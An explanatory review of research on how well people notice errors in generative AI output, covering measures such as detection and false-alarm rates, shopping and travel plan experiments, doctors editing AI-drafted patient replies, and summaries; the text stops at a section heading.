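# Which AI errors people fail to notice in everyday work

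## What it means to notice an error, and how studies measure it

The person who asks a generative AI system for text, code or images usually has to find its mistakes before anyone relies on the output. In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Rosenbaum (2026) describes a book of his own that went through five editorial rounds and more than 4,000 tracked changes. He discovered only later that 26 of its quotations did not hold up when checked, and that AI had made some of them up. A made-up quotation looks like any other, so an editor who is tightening sentences can read it many times without a reason to look up the original.

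For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. Of these, 70% said that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and about three quarters of those who answered a question on checking said they check the output at least some of the time. A survey can't show whether they catch the mistakes, because people can't report errors they didn't notice. To measure that, researchers have to know which errors the output contained and decide what counts as noticing one.

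### Kinds of error

People spot an error by comparing the output with something else. What they need for the comparison depends on the error.

| Kind of error | Example | What the person must compare the output with |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error: a statement that contradicts the source or the world | A summary gives a flat's deposit as $500, and the lease gives $1,500 | The source, or outside knowledge where there is no source |
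| Broken requirement: the facts are right, but the output violates something the user asked for | A plan has a door lock arriving in two weeks, and the user needed it installed within one | The user's own request |
| Omission: something that should be in the output and is not | The summary of a meeting leaves out the only objection to the budget | The whole source, since the page shows no trace of the gap |
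| Hidden assumption: a choice or estimate the AI made without drawing the user's attention to it, on which the answer depends | A sales forecast rests on 3% yearly growth, a figure the AI picked | The working behind the answer, and then outside knowledge of whether the choice is reasonable |
| Silent defect: a fault in a program that still runs and passes the checks provided | A payroll script skips anyone whose start date is 29 February | What the program ought to do in cases the checks never try |

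The lock example comes from *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions such as shopping and travel. *Is That Clear?* separates broken requirements from factual errors. A plan with a broken requirement reported its sources accurately but recommended something the user had ruled out, while a plan with a factual error met every requirement but contradicted a source. The main experiment left out factual errors because hardly anyone in a pilot had found them.

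Error categories often overlap in real work. A hidden assumption can break a requirement, and a made-up quotation is a factual error that readers can't detect from the page alone. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) judged chatbot answers on separate criteria, but they frequently confused correctness with relevance or with groundedness, meaning whether evidence supports the claim. A low quality rating is therefore poor evidence that someone noticed a particular mistake.

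### Four measures under similar names

Studies that report how often people "detected" errors may measure whether people accepted the output unchanged, suspected a problem, named the error, or corrected it.

Zheng and colleagues took the first three measures on the same responses. After reading each plan, participants either said they would use it as it stood or picked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask the assistant. Two researchers then coded whether each written request correctly described the error. At the end of the session, participants were told what the errors were and said for each one whether they had noticed it, had suspected something or had seen no problem. For the group whose assistant answered straight away, Zheng and colleagues could have reported a detection rate of 38% (correctly described the error), 50% (said afterwards that they had noticed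 it), 61% (did not accept the plan unchanged) or 73% (said afterwards that they had noticed it or suspected something).

The 61% overstates how often people noticed errors, because people also ask for changes when they simply dislike a hotel. Treating acceptance as a failure to notice can understate noticing, since someone may see a mistake and decide to accept it. The 50% and 73% rely on the memories of people who had just heard the right answer, which makes it easy to feel they had known it all along. Naming the error is the strictest of these measures. It will undercount, because some people see a problem and don't write about it, but a person can hardly describe a specific mistake by luck. Where a study reports naming, that is the figure to trust as a detection rate, the share of erroneous outputs in which the person noticed the error. A miss is an error the person did not notice.

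Correcting an error takes more than noticing it. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for human oversight, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish monitoring a system from intervening in it. They point out that intervening requires both enough understanding to see that action is needed and the power to take it. A junior analyst may spot a wrong figure but lack the authority to hold back the report, or may replace the figure with another wrong one.

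Data can also show a difference between noticing an error and acting on it. *EduPanel* (2026) tested experts who worked alongside an AI system that rates teaching videos. The experts marked disagreement with 44% of the wrong ratings that the researchers had planted. Yet they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right, so the revisions alone would barely show that they had noticed any errors. Keeping one's own rating may be the right response to a wrong AI rating, so a low revision rate doesn't necessarily mean that the experts failed to notice the errors.

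### Planted errors and field audits

Most of the evidence on detection comes from experiments with planted errors, which researchers put into AI output on purpose so that they know what there is to find. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a study of prompts meant to make users stop and think, is a typical example. The researchers prepared an AI-written plan and draft for each of five office tasks. Three tasks contained exactly one error and two contained none, and everyone who worked on a given task saw the same material. This design lets researchers see who missed which error, compare people who had an aid with people who didn't, and use the error-free tasks to measure how often participants object to correct material.

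The detection rate depends on which errors the researchers choose to plant. In *EduPanel*, experts caught 29% of planted errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four, so planting only large errors would have produced a much higher rate. It is even harder to compare kinds of error when each kind appears in a different task, a limitation acknowledged in the study of office tasks.

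The setting is also artificial. Two of every three plans in *Is That Clear?* contained a mistake, presumably a far higher share than most users see in a working day, and people watch less closely for things that rarely happen. Participants earned £3 plus a £0.20 bonus for care, and nobody's reputation depended on the result. A planted-error experiment also cannot show how often current AI systems make such mistakes, because the researchers set that frequency themselves.

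In a field audit, someone checks finished work, such as published papers or court filings, against its sources. The errors are real, and they got past people who had something to lose. But an audit can't measure the detection rate, because the finished work doesn't show the errors that its authors caught. Suppose an audit finds mistakes in 5 of 100 published reports. The authors may have started with 5 faulty drafts and caught none, or with 50 and caught 45.

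Collections of incidents are weaker evidence than audits because they don't come from checking a defined set of documents. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of AI mistakes in the press kept for the trade publication Press Gazette, can include only mistakes that somebody eventually found. Users' reports have the same limitation. Students' comments in *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) are mostly about made-up citations and information, and the paper suggests that this may reflect what students can detect more than what the systems get wrong most often. Looking up a made-up citation easily proves it false, but no failed search reveals that a summary has slanted a report's conclusion.

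### Why a detection rate needs a false-alarm rate

Reviewers can inflate their detection rate by flagging too much. In an invented example, Ana and Ben each review the same 40 summaries, 20 of which contain an error. Ben flags all 40. Ana flags 22: the 20 with errors and two correct ones. Both have a detection rate of 100%, but Ben's review doesn't help, because someone still has to check all 40 summaries to find the errors. The false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that a person judges to be wrong, captures this difference. It is 100% for Ben and 10% for Ana.

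Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions on uncertain evidence, combines the two rates into a single measure of sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d prime":

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the detection rate. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. d' measures how much more readily a person flags wrong outputs than right ones. If they flag both equally often, d' is 0.

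A rate of exactly 0 or 100% has no finite z. A common fix is to add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Both reviewers then have a hit rate of 20.5/21, or 0.976, with a z of 1.98. Ben's false-alarm rate is also 0.976, so his d' is 1.98 − 1.98 = 0. Ana's false-alarm rate is 2.5/21, or 0.119, with a z of −1.18, so her d' is 1.98 − (−1.18) = 3.16.

Few real reviewers do nearly as well as Ana. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct ratings, giving a d' of about 1.1. They are much better than Ben at telling errors from correct work, even though Ben's detection rate is more than double theirs.

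In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed a framework for human checking of AI outputs. It distinguishes sensitivity, a person's ability to tell errors from correct outputs, from response bias, their tendency to report an error given the same evidence. The distinction matters for anyone trying to improve checking, because a warning label might raise the detection rate merely by making users object to more outputs, including correct ones.

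Many studies cannot compute a useful d' for each person. In *Is That Clear?*, for example, each participant saw three plans, only one of them correct. Running text is also difficult to score because it has no natural count of correct parts that a reader might have flagged. Zheng and colleagues instead coded false alarms from the written requests, which took judgement. On an agreement scale where 1 is perfect, their two coders reached 0.98 on whether a request named the planted error and 0.76 on whether it raised a false alarm.

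Papers also use the same terms differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, while error-detection studies count accepting wrong advice as a miss.

A high d' may also have nothing to do with errors. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses the same formula to measure how well people tell AI teammates from human ones. This is a different skill from noticing errors, because someone can be certain that a machine wrote a paragraph without knowing whether the paragraph is true. In October 2026, a reader noticed a shrimp with two heads on the cover of a Chinese popular science series about marine life, and the publisher began recalling the books. According to Global Times' *‘Two-headed shrimp’ error in AI-generated illustrations prompts recall of marine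 life books* (2026), readers pointed out that the preface credited AI tools with the vast majority of the illustrations. Someone could therefore know where the illustrations came from without noticing the error.

### Automation bias

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technology, worried about how well people check machines long before generative AI. They use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestions without seeking other evidence.

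*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described why people struggle to catch automation's errors in industrial plants and on flight decks. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it is working properly. The operator cannot retrace the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and so can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. Bainbridge observed that making the operator keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking in what they are.

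Someone who checks an AI summary of a report they haven't read is in a similar position. They can tell whether the summary seems acceptable, but checking it fully means reading the report, and they asked for the summary so they wouldn't have to. Unlike the plant operator, who could not keep up with the machine, they usually could do the full check, but they would lose the time the summary saved.

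*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, in which people monitor a machine less closely when other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a tenant transfers a $500 deposit because the summary misstated the amount. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them, as when a manager reads that the meeting approved the budget and doesn't ask whether anyone objected.

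A low rate of error detection doesn't by itself prove automation bias, because people also overlook mistakes in their colleagues' drafts and their own. To show that automation bias is the cause, an experiment needs a comparison group that either does the same task without the AI output or reads the same text under a human author's name.

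## Shopping, travel and housing plans that break a stated requirement

Users should find a broken requirement easier to catch than most errors, because they know what they asked for and don't need to look anything up. Zheng and colleagues tested this on 180 adults from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Ninety-one of them used AI tools daily and 56 weekly, and 143 said they always or often compare options and check details themselves when they work with AI.

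### What there was to notice

Each participant dealt with three of six situations: buying earbuds for cycling, installing a smart lock, spending a night in New York, renting a flat in Chicago, buying a first car and booking dinner for six. Each situation involved three choices, each with one fixed requirement and one open preference. For example, the smart lock had to be installed within a week, but the user could do it personally or pay someone else to.

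The assistant's plan was about 200 words long, with one paragraph for each choice. The correct installation paragraph recommended doing the job yourself for free and finishing within five days. The faulty version made the same recommendation but mentioned that the mounting bracket takes two weeks to arrive. This looks like an ordinary delivery detail and agreed with the plan's sources, so it is an error only because of the one-week deadline.

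The requirements, including the deadline, were in a bulleted list next to the chat, so participants didn't have to remember them. Participants were told to judge each plan against the list. Spotting some of the 18 planted errors took a little arithmetic, though.

| Requirement | Faulty paragraph | What the reader had to work out |
|---|---|---|
| The lock is installed within one week | The bracket takes two weeks to arrive | Two weeks is longer than one |
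| The deposit is at most one month's rent | The deposit is two months' rent | Two months is more than one |
| The neighbour can get in for eleven daily visits, from the 12th to the 22nd | A 7-day access schedule starts on the 12th | Access ends four days early |
| The hotel room costs under $360, including mandatory fees | The room costs $339, plus a $45 fee | The total is $384 |
| The car arrives within 30 days | The car is ready in three weeks, and the next delivery slot is two weeks later | The total is 35 days |

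Each error reached only 20 participants, too few to show whether people miss the sums more often than the plain mismatches.

### The pilot and the missing factual errors

Zheng and colleagues chose to study broken requirements after a pilot with 21 people. Each person judged a correct plan, a plan that broke a requirement and a plan with a factual error. Six people identified the broken requirement, and one identified the factual error.

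That was a good reason to leave factual errors out of the main experiment, because researchers can't measure whether something makes people worse at finding errors that hardly anyone finds. But the pilot is too small to support much else. Six successes out of 21 are compatible with a true detection rate from about 14% to 50%, and one out of 21 is compatible with a rate from about 1% to 23%.

Even the ranking of the two errors is uncertain. The same people judged both plans, so the right comparison is a paired test. Its p-value (the probability of a gap at least this large if both errors were equally easy to find) is 0.06 if the person who found the factual error also found the broken requirement, and 0.13 if not. Both values are above the usual threshold of 0.05.

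The ranking is still plausible, because finding the factual error required opening the source behind a paragraph. In the main experiment, participants opened sources for fewer than half of the plans.

*Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test of a factual error, in which 90 people chose between pairs of SUVs by comparing cargo space with length. Some used an ordinary search engine and 51 used an AI search tool that ran on GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. For the last pair, which included a Toyota whose cargo space the tool tended to get wrong, 93% of those using the search engine chose the right car, against 47% of those using the AI tool. All 27 people who got a wrong answer from the tool chose the wrong car, and none went back to query a particular car or measurement.

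A wrong choice is only indirect evidence that a participant missed an error, but anyone who doubted a figure had good reason to look again, since the task was to pick the right car and participants could run up to ten searches for each pair. Users of the AI tool also rated its results as reliable as users of the search engine rated theirs. The tool gave no links, so users couldn't quickly check a figure by clicking through to a source. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, which greatly affects how often such errors occur but probably has less effect on whether people question a plausible number.

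### What clarifying questions changed

Half of the participants in the main experiment received each plan straight away. The other 90 first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. For the lock, the assistant might ask whether they wanted to fit it themselves or have someone do it, and the plan then followed their choice. Commercial assistants also ask such questions. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* (2025) describes a feature that asks about things like budget and desired features and then compiles a buyer's guide.

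| Measure | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty plans accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Correct plans accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty plans in which participants named the error | 38% | 30% (difference not significant) |
| Faulty plans in which participants later reported noticing the error | 50% | 40% (difference not significant) |
| Average time spent reading a plan before judging it | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

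Even with the requirements next to the chat and an instruction to use them, participants failed to name the error in 62% of the faulty plans (left-hand column). They falsely reported a broken requirement in only 1% of plans, so they weren't flagging things at random.

The questions raised acceptance by 13 percentage points for faulty plans and 15 for correct ones. If every request for changes counts as a flag, d', a measure of how well people told faulty plans from correct ones, was about 0.56 without questions and 0.66 with them. So both groups were about equally poor at telling the plans apart, and the questions mostly shifted participants' response bias towards accepting. These d' values are rough, because many people who asked for changes to a correct plan just wanted something else.

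Clarifying questions are meant to produce some of this extra acceptance. Requests based on personal taste fell from 19% of plans to 11%, presumably because people were getting the quiet hotel or the early table they had asked for. But those requests had probably been stopping some errors by accident, and an assistant that gets the preferences right removes that protection. For example, if a hotel is both noisy and over budget, someone who rejects it for the noise also avoids overspending, without having to add up the bill.

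It is less clear whether the questions made people worse at noticing errors. Both measures of noticing fell, by 8 and 10 points, but differences that size could arise by chance between two groups of 90. Zheng and colleagues rightly don't treat this as proof that the questions had no effect, and say they would need a larger sample to measure any effect.

The evidence for the change in reading time is stronger. People who had answered questions also spent less time on correct plans, so the gap isn't only due to the other group puzzling over mistakes. They felt better understood and were more satisfied, though they didn't trust the assistant significantly more. Although they spent less time on the plans, they still generally agreed that they needed to double-check them, averaging 5.1 on a seven-point scale, against 5.7 in the group without questions.

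### Errors next to a question

The assistant asked about only two of the three choices in each situation, so Zheng and colleagues could compare errors in paragraphs about choices the user had been asked about with errors in paragraphs about the remaining choice. For example, if the assistant asks who should install the lock and the user decides to do it, the paragraph on installation might follow that preference but include a bracket that takes two weeks to arrive, missing the user's deadline. If the assistant had asked only about the type of lock and the neighbour's access, the same error would be in a paragraph about a choice it hadn't asked about.

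Participants named 23% of the errors next to a question and kept 72% of those faulty paragraphs. For errors elsewhere, they named 37% and kept 59% of the faulty paragraphs. That is almost the same as the group that answered no questions, which named 38% and kept 57%. So the questions don't seem to have made people careless about the whole plan, even though they read it faster. They missed more errors mainly in the paragraphs they had already discussed with the assistant.

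One explanation is that the matter felt settled once the assistant had asked about installation and the plan reflected the user's answer, so going over installation again seemed redundant. That habit is reasonable in human conversation, since a shop assistant who asks whether you can fit a lock yourself has probably also remembered that you need it by Friday. In the experiment, however, getting the installation preference right was no evidence that the plan met the deadline.

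The explanation may instead lie in the plan's text. Paragraphs next to a question always followed the user's own choice, while the remaining paragraph followed an option picked at random. Users who would rather do a job themselves may read a paragraph more closely simply because it recommends paying an installer, and so find more of its errors. Zheng and colleagues think both explanations play a part but acknowledge that their design can't separate them. An assistant that knew the preference from earlier chats and never asked would be a good test, since its plan would fit the user without a question and answer that made the matter feel settled.

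It is also uncertain whether people noticed fewer of the errors next to a question. Afterwards, they reported noticing 37% of those errors and 43% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They may have seen some of the errors next to a question but been less inclined to mention them.

### Suspecting a problem and accepting the plan anyway

Zheng and colleagues also compared what participants said about each error at the end of the session with what the same people had done earlier.

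| What participants reported afterwards | Number of faulty plans | Kept the faulty paragraph | Named the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed the issue | 162 | 24% | 72% |
| Suspected a problem | 84 | 90% | 1% |
| Noticed no problem | 114 | 92% | 4% |

People who suspected a problem behaved almost exactly like people who had noticed nothing. Participants kept about 220 faulty paragraphs across both conditions, and in roughly a third of those cases they said afterwards that they had suspected something.

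Participants with a vague doubt could have selected a paragraph and written "does this fit my deadline?", but they asked for a requirement to be checked in only 4% of the faulty plans. The form may have discouraged them. They could mark the paragraphs they wanted changed or use the plan as it stood, but there was no "not sure" button. People who can't say what is wrong with a paragraph may not feel entitled to ask for a different one.

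Or many of them may have suspected nothing at the time and only felt afterwards that they had, which would explain why the two groups behaved alike. Participants had rated their confidence in each plan before they learned about the errors. If the doubts were real, people who later reported suspicion should have given lower ratings than those who reported noticing nothing.

Few other studies can help, because researchers rarely measure doubt. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed 18 studies of how people use AI answers and classed only two as examining scepticism. Most recorded whether people relied on a wrong answer, which doesn't show whether those who did had no doubts or had doubts and ignored them.

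Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, came closer to recording doubt as it happened. They logged the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who worked with a chatbot that gave planted false information. One task was to rank items by importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert. Nine participants paused for a long time and then typed and deleted text in the chat window. Their messages included objections such as "But there is no air on the moon?" The chatbot had instructions to defend its wrong ranking, and these participants tended to adopt it. One reported arguing with the chatbot and being convinced.

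These people acted on their doubts, but only by raising them with the AI that had made the error. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to turn doubt into an outside check, which seems harsh for this task because the quiz rules prohibited looking anything up. Nine people in one task are also weak evidence. Still, their objections were recorded before anyone told them the ranking was wrong, so they can't be the result of hindsight.

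In the lock example, the person with a doubt could have settled it by rereading three bullet points, without the assistant.

Some of the people who noticed an error and kept the paragraph anyway may also have been misremembering. Others may have seen the two-week delay and decided that it didn't matter, which is easy to do when the door is someone else's.

### Would people do better with their own plans?

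Participants in the experiment had no personal stake in the lock, the flat or the car. They read a description of someone's situation for at least 20 seconds, then pressed a button to send a prepared request. Someone who was about to go on holiday and had promised a neighbour a working door code would probably remember the deadline without a list. People might also read more slowly if real money were involved.

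Other features of the experiment made the errors easier to find than they would be at home. Real users seldom have their requirements listed next to the answer, or instructions to compare the two. They may have mentioned a deadline ten messages earlier, or never typed it at all. Real plans can also be much longer than 200 words. The experiment can't show whether its errors were easier or harder to find overall than those in everyday use, so the 38% is better read as a sign that people often miss such errors than as an estimate for users in general.

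Two faulty plans out of three is also a lot, though AI systems do regularly break requirements in demanding tasks. *Trip+* (2026), a test of AI travel planning, examined otherwise valid plans by Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer Google's newest model. These handled dates, hotels and budgets reliably, but 24% got a transport requirement wrong and 10% a meal requirement. In *ComboShoppingBench* (2026), where AI systems must fill a shopping basket within a budget and use coupons correctly, the best of 22 configurations fully succeeded in 61.2% of tasks. Zheng and colleagues adapted their earbuds and lock situations from a third test, *ShoppingComp* by Tou, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in which GPT-5.2 scored below 18%. All three tests use difficult tasks, so everyday requests probably go wrong less often.

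OpenAI warns that its shopping feature can get prices and availability wrong, and encourages users to check the merchant's site. That check could catch a wrong price, but it may not help much when a plan breaks a stated requirement. In the smart lock example, the user would only confirm that the bracket takes two weeks, as the plan had stated.

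## Doctors checking AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors should be better placed to catch errors than people judging a stranger's travel plan, because they have years of training and are answering their own patients. Many American patients now write to their doctor through a portal, a secure website linked to their medical record. More than 100 US health systems use generative AI to help clinicians with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. The clinician is supposed to check each AI draft before sending it.

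Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested that check in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. In a simulation, 20 primary care physicians worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained a significant error, and the researchers looked at whether each doctor corrected it before sending the reply.

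### The four errors

| Error in the draft | Kind | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A misspelt medication name | Factual error | The correct name of the drug |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Factual error | The current guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Harmful omission | The patient's symptoms, and knowledge of what they can mean |
| A reply about stomach viruses to a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis | Harmful omission | The child's symptoms, and knowledge of what they can mean |

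Diabetic ketoacidosis is a life-threatening complication of diabetes in which a lack of insulin turns the blood acidic. It can cause vomiting and stomach pain, so a reply about stomach bugs sounds reasonable. Everything in such a reply may be true of most children who are vomiting, but it is dangerous for this child because it doesn't tell the parents to get help at once.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* reports that the 20 doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one doctor dealt with all four. Five doctors caught the ketoacidosis, and 13 to 15 of them missed each error, according to the clinical reference service epocrates.

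These figures count corrections, so they leave out errors that doctors noticed but didn't fix. A doctor might leave a misspelt drug name, for example, because the patient will know which tablets it means. That explanation is much less plausible for the blood clot or the ketoacidosis.

### Sent untouched, or edited with the error left in

For each faulty draft, seven to nine of the 20 doctors (35% to 45%) sent the reply without editing it. In all, 13 to 15 doctors missed each error, including those who edited the draft but left the error in.

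| What happened to each faulty draft | Doctors out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Sent unchanged | 7 to 9 |
| Edited, with the error not properly fixed | 4 to 8 |
| Error corrected | 5 to 7 |

The middle row is the total number of misses minus the first group. For the ketoacidosis message, that leaves six to eight doctors, compared with five who corrected the error. So most of the doctors who changed that draft still sent a reply that didn't deal with the emergency.

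Doctors who sent the draft unchanged may have skimmed it or not read it at all. A reminder to read before sending might help them, but it would do less for the doctors in the middle row, who had already read the draft closely enough to want something different.

Of the same 20 doctors, 95% found the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them, 80% said they reduced mental workload and 75% considered them safe to use. Only one doctor had corrected all four errors, so at least 14 of the 15 who considered the drafts safe had just sent at least one faulty reply. Their opinion has some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts were sound. But a hospital can't use its doctors' satisfaction as evidence that they are catching the mistakes.

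The study is too small to measure detection rates precisely. When five of 20 doctors caught an error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%, and when seven did, from 15% to 59%. Even a 59% rate would leave about four in ten errors uncorrected. The study can't establish that ketoacidosis was harder to catch than a typo, and with only two errors of each kind it can't show whether doctors miss omissions more often than factual errors. All the participants worked in one hospital system around Baltimore and Washington, and they were answering fictitious patients. With a real patient, a doctor may know the history and has more reason to worry, but the message may also arrive between two appointments at the end of a long day.

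### How a draft steers the doctor

Biro and colleagues suggest several reasons why doctors missed the errors, including automation bias, tiredness and becoming less vigilant after a run of good drafts. These are plausible, but all 20 doctors were given drafts, so the study can't show how many would have recognised the ketoacidosis without one. Trials that deliberately give doctors wrong diagnostic advice are better suited to that question.

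*The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), an older study, compares doctors' replies with and without an AI draft. Six radiation oncologists at a Boston hospital in the Mass General Brigham system answered invented questions from cancer patients. They first wrote their own replies, then edited drafts by GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023. Each doctor handled 26 cases in both stages.

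The doctors' own replies averaged 34 words, while the AI drafts averaged 169 and still averaged 160 after editing. Chen and colleagues also sorted the content of the replies into ten categories. The edited replies had much the same mix as the drafts, and a clearly different mix from the doctors' own replies. The drafts offered more education and self-care advice than the doctors' own replies did, and were less likely to tell the patient to come in, urgently or otherwise.

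The doctors saw a risk of severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments of the drafts and a risk of death in one. The usual reason was that the draft had misjudged how urgent the case was.

Agreement between doctors about the clinical content also rose, from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the doctors had used the drafts only to phrase their own advice more fully, they should have kept disagreeing. Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors were adopting the AI's assessment of the case, and I find no better explanation in their data.

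Adopting a good draft does no harm. Mass General Brigham reports that the doctors judged 58% of the drafts fit to send unedited, and that in 31% of cases they believed a human had written a GPT-4 draft. Nobody had told them who wrote each draft, so blind faith in computers can't fully explain the drafts' influence. A colleague's draft might influence a doctor in the same way.

Interviews with nine eye surgeons in India may help explain how this happens. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) had the surgeons answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, writing some answers from scratch and editing GPT-4o drafts of others. One surgeon said that when she wrote from scratch, she always wondered, "Am I forgetting something?" Another said editing meant reading eight lines and deciding what to add, where to put it and what to delete.

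Doctors checking a draft can easily look only for errors without asking what the patient needs, which they would have to do if they wrote the reply themselves. They could then approve a paragraph about stomach viruses because it is accurate, even if the patient needs a different reply.

Writing replies without drafts also has risks. Other surgeons, who didn't know which answers had started as drafts, rated 14 of 144 hand-written answers as harmful, compared with 7 of 144 edited drafts. The hand-written answers averaged only 90 characters, and some contained too little information to be useful. One patient who asked about taking blood pressure medicine on the day of surgery would have been told only to follow the doctor's instructions. Drafts probably help most with routine questions like this one, where a standard answer suits nearly everyone. The ketoacidosis message was dangerous because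 the standard answer didn't suit that child.

### Why heavy editing doesn't show that doctors catch the errors

In practice, clinicians often ignore the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists two live pilots in which clinicians used 12% and 20% of the drafts. In a third pilot, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but clinicians sent only 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. In a study of more than 55,000 messages at NYU Langone Health in 2023 and 2024, clinicians used the available drafts around 20% of the time, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*.

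This is somewhat reassuring, since an error in a discarded draft never reaches the patient. It also suggests that the doctors in the simulation relied on drafts more than most clinicians do. But clinicians presumably discard drafts that look unhelpful, and a fluent, sympathetic reply that overlooks a blood clot may look helpful.

Doctors' edits to the drafts they keep are harder to interpret. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, followed 919 messages at a Dutch hospital. Clinicians started from the draft in 58% of replies, and fewer than half of those replies shared at least 10% of their final wording with the draft. These results don't support the paper's inference of safe use, because a measure of shared words can't distinguish a corrected mistake from a friendlier greeting.

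In one example from the same paper, a patient who had caught norovirus asked about sending in a stool sample, and the draft advised waiting until three weeks after the symptoms. The doctor's reply said four weeks and added sympathy, a plan for further tests and an invitation to ask questions. The change from three to four weeks may be the only one that affects the test result, but it would add very little to a count of altered words.

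Much of doctors' editing has little to do with medicine. Cheng (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, summarises a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of what doctors change. Edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent, although edits to clinical interpretation took longer per message.

An unedited draft doesn't prove that the doctor missed something, either. The Indian surgeons edited only 34 of the 144 drafts that they could change directly, and they deleted material more often than they added it. One of them read a draft that allowed patients to wash their hair in the bath after a week. He would have said two weeks, but he let it stand because it was "not completely wrong", so an edit log would not show that he had noticed the difference.

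### The Dartmouth estimate

The largest collection of messages, 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians, comes from a rural US health system. In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) used most of these exchanges to train models and tested the drafts on a few hundred. The hospital did not use the models on live messages, although Dartmouth's news release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, describes a portal that uses AI to draft replies. No clinician edited a draft. The researchers estimated how much editing each AI draft would need by comparing it with a reply that a clinician had written independently.

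A second AI model searched the draft for content matching each sentence of the clinician's reply. Anything in the reply without a match counted as an addition the clinician would have to make, and unmatched content in the draft counted as a deletion. With the best prompt, drafts by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has since been superseded, covered 43% of what the clinicians had written, but only 20% of the drafts' text matched the clinicians' replies. Seegmiller and colleagues combine the two figures into a score of 0.26 and interpret it as a 26% reduction in edits.

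On that reading, clinicians would have to do about three quarters of the work themselves, but that estimate includes differences in how clinicians write as well as any errors in the drafts. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, on 40 of the messages, the saving was 24%. Clinicians differ in what they ask, how much they explain and whether they mention what to do if things get worse.

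The comparison is more useful for showing what drafts leave out. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, while three small models without special prompting did so in 2% of their drafts. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking acid reflux medicine wrote about constant nausea. The AI draft suggested that the medicine might require some changes to her diet, while the clinician asked whether she could be pregnant.

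That clinician had not been working from the draft. If Chen and colleagues are right that doctors tend to adopt a draft's assessment, some doctors who read the advice about diet first would never think of pregnancy. They would make fewer edits than the Dartmouth method predicts, and the shorter editing time would look like a success.

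## Summaries of conversations, records and research

A doctor approving a reply can reread the patient's message in a few seconds, but checking a summary fully means reading everything it condenses. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* (Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues, 2025), British primary care doctors timed themselves reading simulated patient records, each covering at least two years. The median was just over seven minutes per record, most of a standard ten-minute appointment. GPT-4 summarised a record in 16 seconds.

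A reader who opens the source can check a false statement by looking for the passage it came from. If a note says the patient takes aspirin, the reader looks for aspirin in the record. An omission leaves nothing to look up, but Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) point out in *OmitEHR* that the checker has to go through the whole record, decide which facts matter and then see whether the summary covers them. That decision takes judgement, because a summary is supposed to leave most things out.

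AI reviewers also struggle to notice missing facts. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave them transcripts of medical consultations, each with a sound note and a flawed copy of it. The reviewers scored the flawed copy lower 79% to 94% of the time, depending on their design, when it had an added or altered statement, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it left out a fact. Guessing would give 50%.

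### Errors in AI-written notes of medical visits

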